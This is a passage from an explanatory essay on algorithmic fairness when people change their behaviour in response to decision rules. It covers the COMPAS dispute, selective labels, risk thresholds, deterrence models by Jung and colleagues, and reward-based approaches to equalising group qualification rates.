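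Later simulations have found long-run gaps under other assumptions. In *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (2024), the gap between groups ended larger than it began for 7 of 20 randomly chosen sets of probabilities. Aiming directly at a long-run goal can also leave many qualified people without loans. One policy in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) reached a state in which about 80% of people in both groups would repay a loan but only about 40% got one.

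Two papers from October 2025 give further reasons for gaps to last. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* models competition for scarce places, such as those at a college, over several generations. Groups that reach parity can become unequal again by chance. If members of an advantaged group also help each other, the gap quickly becomes persistent, although extra places can weaken this effect. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* studies candidates who respond to bias they perceive. When only a tenth of candidates could win a place, the disadvantaged group's representation ratio was 0.2 or less unless the disparity was mild.

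### Learners see only the people they accept

All the loops described so far assume that the learner can measure how many qualified people it rejects. In practice, a learner such as a lender has no outcome data for the people it rejects. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it could bias the learner's estimates.

In the college example, selective labels make the stable outcome with the 0.8 threshold harder to leave. At a threshold of 0.4, the college sees the results of everyone who scores between 0.4 and 0.8, so it can tell if accepting them stops being worthwhile. At 0.8, it accepts none of these students and sees none of their results. The subsidy that raised the uncoached students' rate to 31% was supposed to make the college lower its threshold, but without new results showing that more of them were qualified, the college could leave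 it at 0.8.

In theory, the learner can correct the bias by accepting a small random share of the people it would otherwise reject. If it accepts one in a hundred, it counts each of them a hundred times when it estimates its error rates. A college might be able to do this, but a bank would have to make loans it expects to lose money on. Liu and colleagues note that selective labels remain a large problem in practice.

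Selective data can create a difference between groups even when nobody invests in anything. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2019) models an online market where sellers have good or bad ratings and their quality changes over time. A sale may correct an outdated rating, so ratings are more reliable for sellers who get more work. Suppose a seller's quality changes once every ten years on average, and each sale has a 50% chance of correcting a wrong rating. Among sellers with good ratings, 92% of those who make two sales a year deserve them, compared with 75% of those who make two sales every five years.

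If buyers happen to favour well-rated sellers from one group, those sellers make more sales, their good ratings become more trustworthy, and buyers have good reason to keep favouring them. The rating system treats both groups identically, and the same share of each group is good at the job. Che and colleagues find that this can happen when buyers and sellers find each other easily and ratings track quality moderately well. A marketplace that improves its search and ratings could therefore start to produce discrimination.

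## Which fairness criterion fits when qualification is a choice?

Fairness criteria usually take each group's qualification rate as given. Both sides did the same in the best-known dispute about these criteria, which concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. As Patty and Penn recount, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS misclassified Black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white defendants, and misclassified white defendants as low-risk twice as often as Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally good evidence of reoffending in both groups.

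ProPublica wanted equal error rates and Northpointe defended equal predictive value. Write *π* for a group's base rate, the share of its members who are positive, and PPV for the share of those classified as positive who really are. Then

PPV/(1 − PPV) = *π*/(1 − *π*) × TPR/FPR.

If two groups have the same error rates, the last fraction is the same in both, so the group with the higher base rate has the higher predictive value. This is why, in the earlier example with equal error rates, 86% of the people accepted from one group were qualified but only 63% of those accepted from the other. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a version of this result for risk scores. The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the rule predicts perfectly.

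*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids part of the conflict by applying one criterion to scores and the other to decisions. A score can mean the same thing in every group while the decisions based on it have equal error rates. But a positive decision is still stronger evidence of qualification in one group than in the other.

### One risk threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that neither side's criterion is a good measure of fairness. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat equal risks equally. Suppose detaining someone costs *c* and preventing a crime is worth *b*. Detaining a person with risk *r* gains *rb* − *c* on average, so a court should detain anyone with

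*r* ≥ *c*/*b*.

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the threshold for detention is a 50% risk of crime for everybody. Error rates will usually differ between groups, because risk is distributed differently within them. To equalise them, the court would have to detain some people in one group while releasing riskier people in another.

Treating equally risky people equally can require a court to consider group membership. In Broward County, Florida, women with a COMPAS risk score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A court that used a single cutoff would therefore detain some women who were less risky than men it released.

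Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold may be wrong when equilibrium effects, such as deterrence, outweigh the immediate effects of a decision.

### When people decide whether to offend

*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) studies a court that wants to minimize crime. The court announces a conviction rule, people decide whether to offend, and the court then sees a noisy signal of each person's guilt. Groups differ in what their members stand to gain from crime, for example because one group has fewer legal jobs. But the distribution of signals among offenders is the same in every group, as is the distribution among innocent people. The true positive rate is the share of offenders the court convicts, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent people it convicts.

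Let *ρ* be what a person gains from a crime, *ω* what they gain from staying honest, and *κ* what a conviction costs them. They offend if

*ρ* − *κ* × TPR ≥ *ω* − *κ* × FPR,

which rearranges to

TPR − FPR ≤ (*ρ* − *ω*)/*κ*.

Innocent people can be convicted too, so deterrence depends on the difference between the conviction rates for people who offend and people who don't. The same difference determined how many people invested in Liu and colleagues' model. If a crime would bring someone 6 more than honest work and a conviction would take away 10, they offend when the difference is 0.6 or less.

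To minimise crime, the court makes the gap between the conviction rates of offenders and innocent people as large as possible in each group. Convicting on a particular signal raises both rates, so the court should do it only if the signal is more common among offenders than among innocent people. What a group's members gain from crime affects how many of them offend, but not which signals meet this condition. The best threshold on the signal is therefore the same for every group, and so are both error rates.

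For example, suppose signals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for innocent people and on 2 for offenders. Signals above 1 are more common among offenders, so the crime-minimising threshold is 1. A court that convicts whenever guilt is more likely than not applies the same 50% risk threshold to every group. It counts the group's base rate, *π*, as evidence, so its threshold on the signal is 1 + ½ ln((1 − *π*)/*π*).

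| Rule | Signal threshold | Offenders convicted | Innocent people convicted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least crime, any group | 1 | 84% | 16% | 0.68 |
| Guilt more likely than not, base rate 20% | 1.69 | 62% | 5% | 0.58 |
| Guilt more likely than not, base rate 40% | 1.20 | 79% | 11% | 0.67 |

In the 20% group, the person who offends when the gap is 0.6 or less would commit the crime under the risk rule but not under the crime-minimising rule. The risk rule also convicts innocent people in the 40% group at more than twice the rate of those in the 20% group. A group's base rate is useful evidence, but no individual can change it by behaving differently, so relying on it weakens the incentive not to offend.

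### Fewer crimes and more wrongful convictions

How much crime the larger gap prevents depends on how many people are close to changing their minds. Suppose the two groups' crime rates have settled at 20% and 40% under the risk rule, and each extra percentage point of gap deters half a percent of each group. If the court switches to the common signal threshold, crime falls from 20% to about 15% in the first group, but only from 40% to 39.5% in the second.

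For every 1,000 people in the first group, there are now 54 fewer crimes and 99 more wrongful convictions. The share of convicted people in that group who are guilty falls from 77% under the risk rule to 48%. The standard of proof also differs between the groups. A signal of exactly 1 is equally common among offenders and innocent people, so a defendant with that signal has a probability of guilt equal to their group's base rate. The court therefore convicts borderline defendants with a 15% chance of being guilty in one group and a 40% chance in the other.

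The court in Jung and colleagues' model aims only to reduce crime, so wrongful convictions matter only because they weaken deterrence. If the court also counted the harm to innocent people, the best threshold would generally depend on each group's base rate and on how readily its members respond to incentives. Equal error rates would then no longer follow. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) also notes that the result assumes a designer whose goal is compliance.

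Accuracy is a flawed goal when people change their behaviour in response to the classifier. Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, shows that the most accurate rule can favour people who are less likely to have behaved well. Such a rule would only add mistakes if behaviour were fixed, so its gain in accuracy must come from making behaviour easier to predict. According to *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025), an optimal rule can encourage compliance in one group while discouraging it in another.

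The case for equal error rates also weakens if punishment deters few people. Jung and colleagues assume, without testing it, that people respond to punishment. If people in the example were a tenth as responsive, the switch would prevent only about 5 crimes per 1,000 people in the first group and add 92 wrongful convictions. If nobody responded, every rule would lead to the same amount of crime, and the argument for a common risk threshold would be as strong as before.

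People must also be able to anticipate the rule when they act. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, say that models of this kind suit ongoing choices such as tax compliance, but not behaviour that has already happened, such as past crimes. Jung and colleagues' result therefore doesn't settle the dispute over COMPAS, which rates people who are already defendants.

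### Unequal policing and unequal evidence

In an extension of the model, police choose how often to inspect each group, and the court can convict only people they have inspected. If the police inspect a share *θ* of a group, the deterrent shrinks to *θ*(TPR − FPR). The court still does best by making TPR − FPR as large as possible, so the groups have equal error rates among inspected people, but not in the population as a whole. If the police inspect 40% of one group and 20% of another, the court in the example convicts about 6% of all innocent people in the first group and 3% in the second.

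The police in this model want as many successful inspections as possible, so they shift inspections towards whichever group has more crime until the crime rates are equal. Among the people they inspect, base rates and error rates are then equal across groups, so predictive value is too. The criteria no longer conflict, but only because the police inspect one group more heavily. Jung and colleagues prove that, depending on how people respond, dividing inspections this way can produce either the least or the most crime of any possible division.

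The main result can fail when the evidence is better for one group than for another, much as a single exam cutoff failed when coaching changed what a score meant. Suppose the signals in a second group have the same centres as before but twice the standard deviation. The crime-minimising threshold is still 1 in both groups, but the error rates now differ:

| Aim | Thresholds (clear, noisy evidence) | Innocent people convicted | Gap |
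|---|---|---|---|
| Least crime | 1, 1 | 16%, 31% | 0.68, 0.38 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.5, 1 | 31%, 31% | 0.62, 0.38 |
| Equal deterrence | 2.27, 1 | 1%, 31% | 0.38, 0.38 |

The second row equalises false positive rates by convicting more innocent people in the group with clear evidence, which helps nobody in the other group. The court could instead raise the threshold for the group with noisy evidence to 2, which would cut that group's false positive rate to 16% but also reduce its gap to 0.34. For signals of this kind, Jung and colleagues prove that the best rule with equal false positive rates leads to more crime than the unconstrained rule, but less than any rule with equal deterrence.

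They accept that equal policing and equally good evidence are unlikely in practice. If a rule that minimises crime has unequal error rates, they suggest looking for the cause in how the police gather evidence before imposing a constraint on the court. To compare error rates, a regulator has to find out who was really guilty, but it doesn't have to identify borderline cases, as it would to test for a common risk threshold.

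### Making the groups equally qualified

The fairness criteria don't conflict when groups have equal base rates, but a learner can't equalize base rates when labels are fixed. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) look for rules that lead groups to become equally qualified, so that equal acceptance rates, equal error rates and equal predictive value can all hold once people have responded. This approach can't work if people respond only by gaming, because gaming leaves base rates unchanged.

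Equal error rates can also leave groups unequally qualified when people really improve. Suppose a job is worth 1 and, in both groups, a test with a single threshold passes qualified people 68 percentage points more often than unqualified people. Becoming qualified is then worth 0.68. If the cost of doing so is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 2 in group B, 68% of A and 34% of B become qualified. The employer could narrow this difference by using a threshold for A that distinguishes qualified from unqualified people less well, but then the error rates would differ. Somerstep and colleagues prove that an employer with one threshold per group faces this problem whether the disadvantaged group has higher costs or lower starting skills.

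An employer that assesses many skills has more options because it can choose how much weight to give each one. The weights on skills that people can learn affect how much they learn, so the employer can use them to bring the groups' qualification rates together. It can equalise the error rates with the weights on skills that nobody can change, since these don't affect learning. Somerstep and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist under simplifying assumptions, including normally distributed skills and only one kind of disadvantage at a time. In a simulation with both kinds, their algorithm almost eliminated the differences on its training data but not among new workers. The method requires the employer to know how workers will respond, and it doesn't account for what happens to people before the population reaches its long-run state.

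Somerstep and colleagues present this as reform without unequal treatment, but they equalise only the groups' statistics. The employer still uses different weights for each group, so two applicants with identical interview results can have different chances of getting the job.

Penn and Patty instead change what a decision is worth. In the example, if the job were worth 2 to members of group B, 68% of both groups would become qualified, and the groups would have equal error rates and equal predictive value. They prove that some combination of rule and rewards can always make both measures equal across groups. The learner first adds randomness to its decisions until the groups have equal error rates, then sets the rewards so that the groups become equally qualified. The same decision may therefore have different consequences for different groups. Fines that rise with income already work this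 way, but paying one group twice as much for the same job would be much harder to defend.

Sometimes the same reward produces equal compliance in both groups. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, the cost of complying with a requirement averages 0 in the first group, with a standard deviation of 2, and 1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1. People with negative costs comply without a reward, which is 50% of the first group and 16% of the second. If the reward is large enough to persuade everyone whose cost is 2 or less, 84% of each group complies.

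If the second group's average cost is −1 instead, 84% of its members comply without any incentive. A single reward can then equalise the groups' compliance rates only if it is negative, which penalises compliance and lowers it to 16% in both groups. If one group's costs are higher across the whole distribution, no single reward can equalise the rates.

### Which differences the law allows

A court that uses different risk thresholds for different groups may seem unfair and may be breaking the law. As Corbett-Davies and Goel described US law in 2018, courts closely scrutinise government decisions that explicitly depend on race or gender. They still allow some of these decisions. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved the use of separate risk tools for men and women because they were more accurate.

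In Jung and colleagues' simplest model, the crime-minimising court applies one threshold to the evidence without needing to know anyone's group. The risk thresholds of 15% and 40% result from the groups' different crime rates. A court with a common risk threshold must know each person's group, because it counts the group's crime rate as evidence against them. A ban on using group membership would therefore be a bigger obstacle to a common risk threshold than to equal error rates.

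When the evidence is noisier for one group, the court has to apply a different threshold to each group to equalise error rates, and it may also have to randomise some decisions. A defendant could then be convicted on evidence for which someone from another group would have been acquitted.
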